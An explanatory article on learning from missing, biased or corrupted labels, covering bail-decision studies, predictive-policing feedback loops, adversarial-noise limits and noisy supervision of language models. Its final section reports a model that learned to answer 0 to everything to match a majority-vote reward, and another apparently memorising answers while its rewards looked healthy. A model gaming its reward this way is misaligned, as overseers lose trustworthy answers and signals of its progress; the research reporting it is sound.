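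The estimates of 10 and 40 per cent are outside the bounds, so an analyst could reject the assumptions behind them without knowing the true rate. The bounds can't show which of the other estimates is better.

Chen and colleagues consider the assumption behind their formula too strong for most uses. When it doesn't hold, they train the model to minimize its largest possible loss within the bounds. If the model only has to predict whether someone will appear, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it predicts a failure to appear when the midpoint of the range is above 50 per cent. In the example the midpoint is 24 per cent, so the model predicts that the defendant will appear. It would make the same prediction anywhere in the range, so the missing outcomes don't affect the decision.

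### Testing whether a judge predicts well

Bounds can also help separate bad predictions from unusual aims. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) starts from the idea that a judge who predicts accurately will jail everyone above some level of risk. The judge may choose any level and use anything seen in the courtroom, but the average risk must then be below that level among the people released and above it among the people jailed. If any group of released defendants has a higher failure rate than some group of jailed defendants could have, the judge is making systematic mistakes.

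Suppose that among defendants with low-risk files, the most lenient judges jail 4 per cent, and another 5 per cent are released and fail to appear. Then at most 9 per cent of such defendants would fail to appear if all were released. A stricter judge jails 20 per cent of them, and another 4 per cent are released and fail to appear. That leaves at most 5 per cent who are in jail and would have failed to appear, or a quarter of those jailed. If 40 per cent of the high-risk defendants released by the same judge fail to appear, no single risk cutoff can explain both decisions. Whatever the judge learned about the defendants in court, jailing some of the high-risk group and releasing some of the low-risk group instead would have led to fewer failures.

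A judge might deliberately apply a different level to some defendants, for example by being more lenient towards the young. The test allows for this by comparing only defendants in the same age group, but the analyst has to decide in advance which features can change the level. Rambachan proves that if every feature can change the level, or if the missing outcomes can take any value, the test can't detect mistakes.

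Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. They either held the level constant or let it vary by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony. After correcting for the number of tests, they found mistakes by five to eight of the judges (20 to 32 per cent). Without the correction, the figures were 48 to 56 per cent. The estimate that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes comes from this result, though it covers only the busiest judges. It is a minimum because a judge passes the test if any private information could explain the decisions.

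The judges who failed the test treated high-risk and low-risk defendants too much alike. The test found their clearest mistakes only among defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. Rambachan estimates that letting a model decide only these extreme cases would do at least as well as the judges on a combined measure of failures and jailing. Letting the model decide all of the judges' cases could make the result up to 25 per cent worse, depending on how much weight society gives to unnecessary jailing.

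Rambachan's test requires weaker assumptions than Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison, which pools the judges and so assumes they have the same aims and equally good private information. But the test can still misclassify an aim as an error. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which aren't in the data and might affect both a defendant's risk and the judge's view of how harmful jail would be. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so today's judges may do better or worse than those studied.

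### Accuracy and fairness when outcomes are missing

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a fairer model would be less accurate. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the frontier between fairness and accuracy in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. A model is on the frontier if no other model is fairer, or more accurate for either group, without being worse on another of these three measures. This matters legally because American employers may have to abandon a selection method if a less discriminatory one would serve them equally well.

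Without knowing the missing outcomes, we can't be sure how accurate the current model is or where the frontier lies. Liu, Molinari and Velez solve this problem for one common way of measuring accuracy and fairness. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, which can be calculated without knowing any outcomes. They show how to check whether the current model could be on the frontier for some possible set of missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

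This is possible because some decisions are wrong whatever the jailed defendants would have done. Suppose judges released 90 per cent of defendants with a certain file, and 70 per cent of those released failed to appear. The true rate of failure to appear is between 63 per cent, if everyone jailed would have come to court, and 73 per cent, if none of them would have. Predicting that these defendants will appear is therefore wrong more often than right. An alternative model can change decisions like these without widening the gap between the groups.

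Getting a single frontier requires assuming that, among people with the same file, judges' choices are unrelated to risk. That assumption is false for the 1,000 defendants, because the judge jailed those who came alone. The method has not yet been tested on real decisions because the software and applications are still in development.

### When every judge shares the same bias

All of these comparisons depend on judges making different decisions. If every judge jails everyone with a certain kind of file, the records contain no outcomes for those defendants, and their failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. Giving extra weight to similar defendants who were released doesn't work, because there are none. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections can fail in this way even if the file contains everything the judges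 saw.

That paper proposes filling in the missing labels with the outcome the experts seem to expect. If all judges would jail a defendant, the model learns that the defendant would have failed to appear. This makes sense if the judges agree because they know something, but if they agree because of a shared prejudice, the model learns the prejudice as fact. The jail decisions alone don't show why the judges agree.

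When judges share a milder bias, the records still include some outcomes for the group it harms, but fewer than for other defendants. Suppose the most lenient judges release 95 per cent of white defendants and 70 per cent of Black defendants with identical files. Because the outcomes of jailed defendants are unknown, the range of possible failure rates is 5 percentage points wide for the white defendants and 30 for the Black defendants. A court that jails people whenever it can't rule out a high risk would jail more Black defendants for lack of evidence, and jailing them would prevent it from ever getting that evidence.

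Judges in New York may share some bias. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) estimate that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants remains after accounting for differences in their risk of misconduct. Training a model on the same data doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In their study of algorithms, Arnold and colleagues found that a model without data on defendants' race recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way.

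In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull use the trend across judges to correct such a model. They estimate how each feature differs between white and Black defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and subtract that difference before training. This removed a 2.5 percentage point gap in predicted risk and reduced average squared error by 12.1 per cent. The correction can work even if every judge is harsher on Black defendants, as long as some judges release enough of them for the trend to be reliable.

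Replacing the judges with one model would remove the differences between judges that make such corrections possible. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a model scores each applicant, and outcomes are recorded only for those above a threshold. If the developer retrains the model on those people alone, the developer may never discover that the model was wrong about the others. A court could avoid this by releasing a few randomly chosen defendants whom the model would jail, but it would have to accept some additional failures to appear.

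### When the outcome is an arrest

A court knows when someone fails to appear, but it usually learns of a new crime only if the police make an arrest. Many places ask judges to consider the risk of new crimes, and models for those courts often use arrests as the label. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, people who behave the same way will have different arrest records. Comparing judges can't correct this, because even if a judge released everyone and no labels were missing, the labels would still record arrests rather than crimes. Arnold and colleagues' correction has the same limitation, since their measure of misconduct includes new arrests.

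Adding more information to the model can make the problem worse, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, since each crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to commit another crime, but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model that includes neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better and crimes worse.

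Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model is better without a feature if, after accounting for the other features, it is associated with a higher predicted risk of arrest but a lower true risk of crime, or the reverse. They illustrate this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county. The data on later arrests were real, but they had to simulate the crimes because nobody had a record of them. Whether a model should use someone's neighbourhood therefore depends on how neighbourhood is related to crime, which can't be worked out from arrests alone.

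## Police records that direct the next patrol

A model that predicts arrests instead of crimes does more harm when the police act on it, because patrols based on its predictions produce the next batch of arrests. Predictive policing systems work this way. Some forecast where crimes will happen, others forecast who will commit crimes or be victims of them, and nearly all learn from old police records.

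Some police records were made while the police were breaking the law. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) examined 13 American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive policing systems around the time that courts or government investigators documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine, the system could have drawn on records made during the misconduct. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

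### Chicago's list

From 2012, Chicago's police used a Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The version released in 2017 covered 398,684 people. Most of the inputs came from arrest records, including how often the police had arrested someone for violence, drugs or illegal use of a weapon. An arrest counted even without a conviction, so it could raise the score of someone who had committed no crime.

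Chicago's arrest records were unreliable in those years. Federal investigators who reviewed the department's files from 2011 to 2016 found that video or other evidence contradicted some officers' reports. Some of these reports had led to false arrests and convictions. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, found that many street stops in 2012 and 2013 were unlawful and that these fell disproportionately on Black residents.

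A false report could therefore lead to an arrest, which could raise the person's score and bring more police attention. Richardson and colleagues infer this path from the dates and the list's inputs, and don't trace any single false arrest to a score. The research organisation RAND found that people on an early version of the list were 50 per cent more likely than similar people to have a contact card (the form officers fill in after a street stop) in the following year.

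Police can also gain both from recording too little crime and from recording too much. In a survey, more than a hundred retired senior officers in New York said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate the figures. Some commanders talked victims out of filing complaints, which reduced the amount of serious crime on record, while some officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. An analyst of such records can't assume that all the errors are in the same direction, as seemed reasonable for Gujarat's auditors.

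### Drug crime in Oakland

Even accurate arrest records can mislead about where crime happens. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this with drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys measure drug use independently of the police. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics, then used a 2011 national survey to estimate how many people in each square of a grid used illegal drugs. The estimated rate was about the same across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

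They then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors of these systems at the time. It borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. The forecast for square r at time t is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μᵣ is the square's background rate and the sum covers its earlier recorded incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast by θω at first, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. The squares with the highest forecasts get extra patrols the next day. The formula doesn't include race, but a recorded drug crime raises the forecast wherever the police happened to find it.

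The algorithm, run on each day of 2011, would have sent patrols back to areas that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would find 20 per cent more crime and added those crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares widened. The 20 per cent was a guess, so the run shows the direction of the feedback but not how strong it would be in practice.

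The drug-use estimate is the weak point because it can't show whether people in West Oakland use more drugs than demographically similar people elsewhere in the country, and it assumes that people commit drug crimes near home. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. Home addresses are a poorer guide for the remaining third or so, which includes dealing. Still, errors like these could hardly account for most of a 200-fold difference.

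### Equal crime, unequal records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, red for district A and black for district B. Every day a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, he or she adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

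Suppose the districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left six records from A and four from B. To keep the example short, let every patrol find one incident. Five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled | Records from A | Records from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 60% | A | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 67% | B | 8 | 5 |
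| 4 | 62% | A | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 64% | A | 10 | 5 |

The record now has twice as many incidents from A as from B, and every new entry describes a real crime. But nobody recorded what happened in the district without a patrol, much as courts never see how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

Other draws would have given different results. On the first day, A's share has a 60 per cent chance of rising to 7/11 and a 40 per cent chance of falling to 6/11, so its average stays at 60 per cent. The same holds on every later day, so on average the original imbalance never shrinks. In any one run, the share eventually settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. With six and four records, A ends up with more than half of the patrols in about three runs out of four. With 600 and 400, its final share is nearly always between 57 and 63 per cent,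 so a longer history of uneven policing makes the error more likely to persist.

If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the loop eventually sends all the patrols to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues give the example of an officer who finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other. The right split is about 48 to 52, but in the urn model every patrol eventually goes to the second district. This happens slowly. By the time the first district's records have grown a thousandfold, the second's have grown only about two-thousandfold.

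Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's data to compare the Oakland district that had the most recorded drug incidents with a randomly chosen one. The first had 609 records and the second had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. In proportion to drug use, the first district should have received 61 per cent of the patrols, but its share in the simulation went to 100 per cent.

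Residents' own reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not a patrol came that day. Suppose these reports count as much as the incidents that officers find, and both follow the true crime rates a and b. In the urn model, the share of patrols going to A then settles at the x that solves

x = (1 + x) · a / [(1 + x) · a + (2 − x) · b]

For the two Oakland districts, this gives 66 per cent instead of 61. The remaining error is small only because the formula assumes residents everywhere report crimes at the same rate.

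### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the record by discarding a larger share of the incidents found in places where patrols are more common. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the department drops 90 per cent of the incidents that officers find there and 10 per cent of those they find in B. Suppose that over 100 days, officers make 90 visits to A and 10 to B, and find an incident on half of their visits to each. On average, the department keeps 4.5 of the 45 incidents from A and 4.5 of the 5 from B, so the record now correctly shows equal crime in the two places.

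Survey statisticians get the same balance without throwing data away. They divide each observation by the probability of making it, a method called the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The 45 incidents in A count as 45 / 0.9 = 50, and the 5 in B count as 5 / 0.1 = 50. An officer who visited both districts every day would have found 50 incidents in each.

This works only if every district has some chance of a patrol. Where the chance is zero, patrols record no incidents to weight. Where it is very small, the estimate is very unreliable. If B gets a patrol on 1 per cent of days, the probability that officers find nothing there in 100 days is 61 per cent, and the estimate is then zero. Otherwise each recorded incident counts as 100, so the estimate is at least twice the true figure of 50. A department that always patrols the highest-ranked squares would have to send some officers elsewhere at random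 and record the probability of each place being patrolled.

In 300 simulated year-long runs of PredPol's algorithm, filtering the incidents this way made the patrol shares fluctuate noisily around the right value. The method doesn't require access to the vendor's software, because it changes only the input data. Residents' reports don't need filtering, since they don't depend on where the officer went.

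The correction adjusts for where officers looked but not for what they wrote down, so reweighting Chicago's files would not have removed the false arrests. If officers in A record two incidents where officers in B would record one, the weighted data will show twice as much crime in A for the same behaviour. Ensign and colleagues assume that patrols find crime at its true rate, and acknowledge that their solution might fail without this assumption.

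### The Los Angeles trial

The evidence described so far comes from simulations, but *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyses a real trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers got a map marked with 20 boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. The trial randomly assigned either PredPol's algorithm or the division's own crime analyst to choose the boxes, and the officers didn't know which had chosen them.

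The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but more crime was recorded there too. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions and lower on the algorithm's days in the third (8.5 per cent compared with 14.9). Brantingham and colleagues conclude that arrests rose because the algorithm was better at finding places with crime. They disclose that two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol and were directors of the company.

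The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not greatly change who was arrested in the short run. It can't show that either method was fair, because the analysts worked in the same department, and if both methods sent too many patrols to the same neighbourhoods, the comparison would show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues say their results don't show whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also had too little data to rule out a rise in stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest.

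The trial also didn't test for feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same divisions, so whatever officers recorded on one kind of day could influence later maps of both kinds. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* that the analysis didn't examine where police became concentrated after long use.

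The trial also targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which the police mostly hear about from victims, so its results don't contradict the Oakland simulation. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be warranted if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

### Whether victims' reports are a sounder record

PredPol said it left out drug offences and traffic citations to avoid officers' bias, and relied on victims' reports. For burglary this is an improvement, since a patrol in one district doesn't stop people in another from calling the police. But not all victims call, and Richardson and colleagues cite a Department of Justice estimate that less than half of violent crimes are reported to the police.

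Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 60 in one and 30 in the other. A model trained on the reports sends two-thirds of the patrols to the first district. Weighting the reports by patrol probability doesn't correct the gap, because patrols didn't cause it. The district with fewer patrols may be the one whose residents trust the police least. In Maricopa County, Arizona, federal investigators found that discriminatory policing had made victims and witnesses less willing to come forward, so police misconduct can corrupt even records that start with a report from the public.

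Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of this problem by Akpinar and others, based on Bogotá. The simulation generated artificial crimes, then removed some according to each district's reporting rate. Two different models predicted too few hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of how much crime occurred there.

Police also decide which reports to accept and how to classify them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. In Los Angeles, the police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence on whether the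 misclassified records reached PredPol.

The direction of the resulting bias varies. In Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore, models trained on all recorded crimes from 2018 and 2019 sometimes sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was fairer on average than traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. But its bias grew faster, so it might later become the less fair of the two.

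Victims' reports are therefore the better record where victims usually call the police and the police write down what they say. Elsewhere, a department needs a crime survey like the one Bradshaw and Blei used for campus assaults, but with enough people in each district to estimate that district's reporting rate. National surveys are too coarse for this, which is why Lum and Isaac had to build a synthetic population of Oakland.

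### Use and regulation in 2026

Standalone predictive policing products have become less common in the United States, according to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. Chicago ended its list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, where the company started, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica, and the police technology company SoundThinking later took over its clients and now sells prediction as part of a larger package. The methods are still in use, and it is now harder for outsiders to tell which records they draw on.

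Law enforcement agencies also still make predictions about individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of any specific crime.

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict crime by profiling individuals. Systems that predict where crime will happen are still spreading, and Statewatch's *New technology, old injustice* (2025) describes police forces across Europe developing and using them.

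Britain has no comparable ban, although the Green MP Siân Berry proposed one in June 2025, as Computer Weekly reported. The government is spending £4 million on a crime-mapping system that it wants in use by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. Most decisions about police AI in England and Wales have so far been up to individual chief officers, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) argues that forces have introduced these tools without any governance or oversight.

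## When most of the data may be corrupt

The corrections so far all rely on knowing something about how the errors arise. The hiring correction depends on the evaluator marking people down at a fixed rate, and reweighting police records requires the probability of each patrol. A recorder who knows what the analyst assumes can choose errors that violate the assumption. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied what a learner can still guarantee against such an adversary. In their model, each example comes from the adversary with probability β. The adversary knows the truth and the learner's algorithm, has unlimited computing power, and can supply any case with any label.

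### A limit of about 9 per cent

Kearns and Li prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below ε only if

β < ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent. Random flips are much easier to handle. For many kinds of rule, a learner can cope with flip rates of almost 50 per cent. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) calls random flips benign noise because they affect all examples in the same way.

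The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same record. Suppose foundries always break the pollution limit and bakeries never do. In world 1, dye works also break it and paper mills comply, while in world 2 the two are swapped. The honest part of the record has 1,000 violations and 1,000 clean reports. In world 1, dye works account for 100 of the violations and paper mills for 100 of the clean reports. The adversary adds 100 false violations by paper mills and 100 false clean reports for dye works.

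| Plants | World 1 | World 2 | Recorded violations | Recorded clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dye works | violate | comply | 100 | 100 |
| Paper mills | comply | violate | 100 | 100 |
| Foundries | violate | violate | 900 | 0 |
| Bakeries | comply | comply | 0 | 900 |

In world 2 the adversary does the reverse and produces the same record. Only 200 of the 2,200 entries, or 9 per cent, are false, but they all concern the two kinds of plant that differ between the worlds. A learner that classifies dye works as compliant will miss 10 per cent of the violators in world 1, while one that classifies them as violators will misclassify 10 per cent of the compliant plants in world 2. An adversary that controls more than 9 per cent of the entries can produce the same record by making some of its entries true.

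More data doesn't help at or above the limit, and just below it a learner needs a great many examples. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* shows that the number needed is at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ, where Δ is the distance below the limit and d measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. Kearns and Li show that further below the limit, when β is less than ε/4, a learner with enough data and computing time can pick the rule that contradicts the fewest labels.

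A record with only one kind of label is more fragile. Suppose a plant counts as a violator if it meets every condition on an unknown list drawn from n yes-or-no features, and the learner sees only recorded violations. The limit is then below ε/(n − 1), even when the flips are random. For 11 features and an error rate ε of 10 per cent, this bound is 1 per cent.

About 29 per cent of the control group's readings in the Gujarat audits were false. If an adversary could freely choose the contents of that share of a record, no learner could guarantee an error rate below 40 per cent. The auditors had less freedom, since they mostly erred in one direction and did not invent plants.

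### A short list of answers

When honest data are a minority, a learner can't always find the right answer, but it may be able to narrow the possibilities to a few. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, assume that a share α of the data is honest and that the rest could be anything. If α is one half, the false data can be a copy of the honest data shifted to one side. The learner then can't tell which copy is real, but it could still report both answers. This approach, called list-decodable learning, succeeds if at least one answer on a short list is close to the truth.

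Suppose the record has 1,000 smoke readings from one plant, and only 300 are genuine. The genuine readings centre on 240 milligrams with a standard deviation of 10. Somebody has invented 350 readings around 100 and another 350 around 140. The average of the whole record is 156 and the median is close to 140, so both are badly wrong.

Suppose a learner knows that at least 30 per cent of 1,000 readings are uncorrupted, and that uncorrupted readings lie close together. The learner can then look for tight groups of about 300 readings, and there can be at most three separate groups of that size. Here the groups are centred on 100, 140 and 240. One trusted reading of 236 is enough to choose 240, because a trusted reading would have to be off by about five standard deviations to be closer to the wrong group. The corrupt record is still useful because the average of 300 uncorrupted readings is much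 more precise than one trusted reading.

The forger could instead put the false readings close to the honest ones, where they are harder to separate. But if all 700 were around 250, the average would be 247, only 7 milligrams too high. False data has to be far from the honest data to do much damage, and then it forms a separate group.

One-dimensional data can be sorted by eye, but this is much harder with many features. If each case has 10,000 measurements, a typical honest case is about 100 standard deviations from the average of the honest cases. Charikar and colleagues' algorithm first gives every data point its own estimate, and forces all the estimates to lie inside a small ellipse. It removes points that stretch the ellipse too much, then looks for clusters among the remaining estimates and repeats the process on each cluster. The list has about 1/α answers, and the best one is within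 a constant times

σ · √(log(2/α) / α)

of the true average. With 30 per cent honest data, this is about 2.5σ times the constant, however many features there are. The number of trusted cases needed to choose from the list grows only with the logarithm of its length.

The method puts no condition on the false data, but the variance of the genuine data can't exceed σ² in any direction, and there must be at least as many genuine points as features. For problems other than estimating an average, the variance limit applies to how strongly each genuine point influences the estimate.

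The truthful points must also resemble a random sample of the truth, which is hard to achieve when the recorder lies selectively. Of 1,000 typical control readings in Gujarat, about 712 were truthful, but only 22 per cent of those were violations, compared with 44 per cent of all readings. The largest truthful subset with the right mix has about 350 readings. The usable value of α is therefore about 0.35 instead of 0.71, and the learner can guarantee only a list of candidate answers.

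Charikar and colleagues' guarantee is also nearly meaningless for linear classification, where a learner predicts labels from features, because a rule that ignores the features already meets it. Even for averages, a trusted sample only helps choose an answer from the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the chosen answer was also inaccurate.

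### Estimating flip rates from a trusted sample

For labels, a trusted sample is more often used to estimate the flip rates. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, call their version gold loss correction. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data to predict the recorded label.
2. Run it on the trusted cases whose true label is i, and average the probabilities it gives to each recorded label j. The average estimates the chance that a true i goes into the record as j.
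3. Train a second model to predict true labels. On untrusted cases, convert its predictions into predictions of the recorded label using the estimated flip rates, and compare those with the record. On trusted cases, compare its predictions with the true labels directly.

The second step assumes that, once the features are known, the true label has no further effect on the recorded one. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because whoever assigns bad labels usually doesn't know the truth, but a captured recorder often knows it and hides it. The assumption still holds if the features completely determine the true label.

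In the hiring example, a model trained on Group B's record gives promising applicants a 45 per cent chance of a positive label and the others 5 per cent. In a trusted sample of qualified members, 90 per cent are promising, so the average prediction is 41 per cent and the estimated flip rate is 59 per cent, when the true rate is 50. For unqualified members the estimate is 9 per cent instead of 0. The two errors happen to cancel out when the model is used to choose whom to accept, but the corrected model would treat promising applicants as certain to be qualified, when only 90 per cent are. If the trusted cases also have recorded labels, as with Gujarat's back-checks, the analyst can avoid the assumption by counting how often the recorded and trusted labels disagree.

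Most of the original experiments used small networks and artificial errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Hendrycks and colleagues changed labels to another class at eleven rates, from none to all. With 5 per cent of the data trusted, their correction method had an average error of 6.6 per cent across these rates, compared with 53.3 per cent without correction and 39.6 per cent for a model trained only on the trusted data. The label changes depended only on the true class, which suited the method.

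Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a larger network on a million clothing pictures from online shops, whose labels contained real errors. The correction reached 80.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.0 per cent for an older method that estimates flip rates without trusted labels. The gain was also small when the labels came from a weak classifier that was right only 40 per cent of the time. With 1 per cent of the data trusted, the correction lowered the error from 28.3 to 26.9 per cent. The weak classifier's mistakes were apparently scattered enough for the uncorrected model to average most of them out.

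### The errors a student inherits

The weak classifier's labels were wrong 60 per cent of the time, but a model trained on them was wrong only 28 per cent of the time. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well its student will do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what determines the student's error when the student is a linear model and squared error measures the mistakes. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can reproduce, and so inherits, and a part that it filters out:

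supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student does better than its supervisor when the filtered part is larger than A.

Suppose a student predicts violations from a plant's fuel and size. If an auditor is lenient towards friends, and friendship is unrelated to fuel or size, the student can't learn whom to favour. If the auditor is lenient towards coal plants, the student learns to favour them too. In Li and Cai's example, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures could arise if A is 2 and the supervisors' error consists of a part of size 1, which the student inherits in the first world, and a part of size 4, which it inherits in the second.

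Unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which supervisor to use. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same cases, supervisors' labels and trained students. In one world, training on the first supervisor's labels increases the error by 1, and in the other it reduces the error by 3. Without clean labels, any procedure for deciding whether to train the student will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

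The clean labels needed to choose a mix of supervisors can be fairly cheap. The expected extra error from choosing the wrong mix is at most

v · d / n

where n is the number of clean labels, v limits how much those labels vary around what is already known, and d counts the differences between the students that remain unresolved. With m supervisors, d is at most m − 1, however complex the student is. For five supervisors, v equal to 1 and 200 clean labels, the extra error is at most 0.02. Deciding whether a student will beat its supervisor is expensive when the two are close, because halving the gap quadruples the number of labels needed.

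Randomly chosen clean labels can miss rare cases. If a recorder lies only about one kind of plant, which makes up one case in 1,000, a random sample of 100 cases has a 90 per cent chance of including none of those plants. Li and Cai's experiments were all synthetic, and their theory doesn't cover students that learn nonlinearly, as language models do when developers retrain the whole network.

### Rewarding a model for its own wrong answers

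Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train language models to reason. The model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches a key, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that wrong answers to open questions don't fall into a fixed set of classes, so there is no table of flip rates to estimate in this setting.

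Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how much of the answer key can be wrong. For most tests, they took 2,048 problems that a model could solve some of the time and corrupted the answers to a share of them. For each of these, they collected 96 answers from the model and replaced the correct answer in the key with the model's most common wrong one. They used small Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and problems in mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs.

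With up to 30 per cent of the answer key corrupted, most models did about as well on new problems as with a clean key. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent corrupted. Llama got worse in both subjects once 50 per cent was corrupted. Qwen got worse at the same point on the graph puzzles, which probably resemble little of the text it had learned from.

Llama's rewards during mathematics training were nearly the same regardless of how much of the answer key was wrong, so a developer watching them would not have noticed a problem. The model was apparently memorising answers. In a related test with only eight training problems, Llama's written reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did.

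Kearns and Li's limit applies to a learner that gets all its information from the corrupt data. Qwen's tolerance doesn't contradict it, because Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics from other text. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes earlier work in which models improved even with a completely wrong key, possibly because training brought out reasoning they already had. Rahman and colleagues' attempt to repair Llama supports this explanation. They trained its base version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions. After both stages, though not after the worked solutions alone, it improved even with 70 per cent of the key wrong.

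Replacing the key entirely with the model's own majority answer was riskier. One Qwen model improved on science problems at first, then learned to answer 0 to everything, because identical answers always agree with the majority. On a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer.

### Why repeated errors do more harm

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Three give the right answer, two give the same wrong answer, 12, and the other three give different wrong answers. If the answer key lists 12, training makes 12 more likely and the right answer less likely. Each problem came up about 15 times in Rahman and colleagues' main runs, and a corrupted key pushed the model towards the same mistake each time. If the key instead listed a wrong number that the model never gives, no attempt would earn a reward and the model would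 learn nothing from the problem.

Random errors partly cancel out. If the checker makes a random mistake on 20 per cent of attempts, a right answer earns a reward 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), such errors mainly slow learning as long as right answers earn rewards more often than wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with this.

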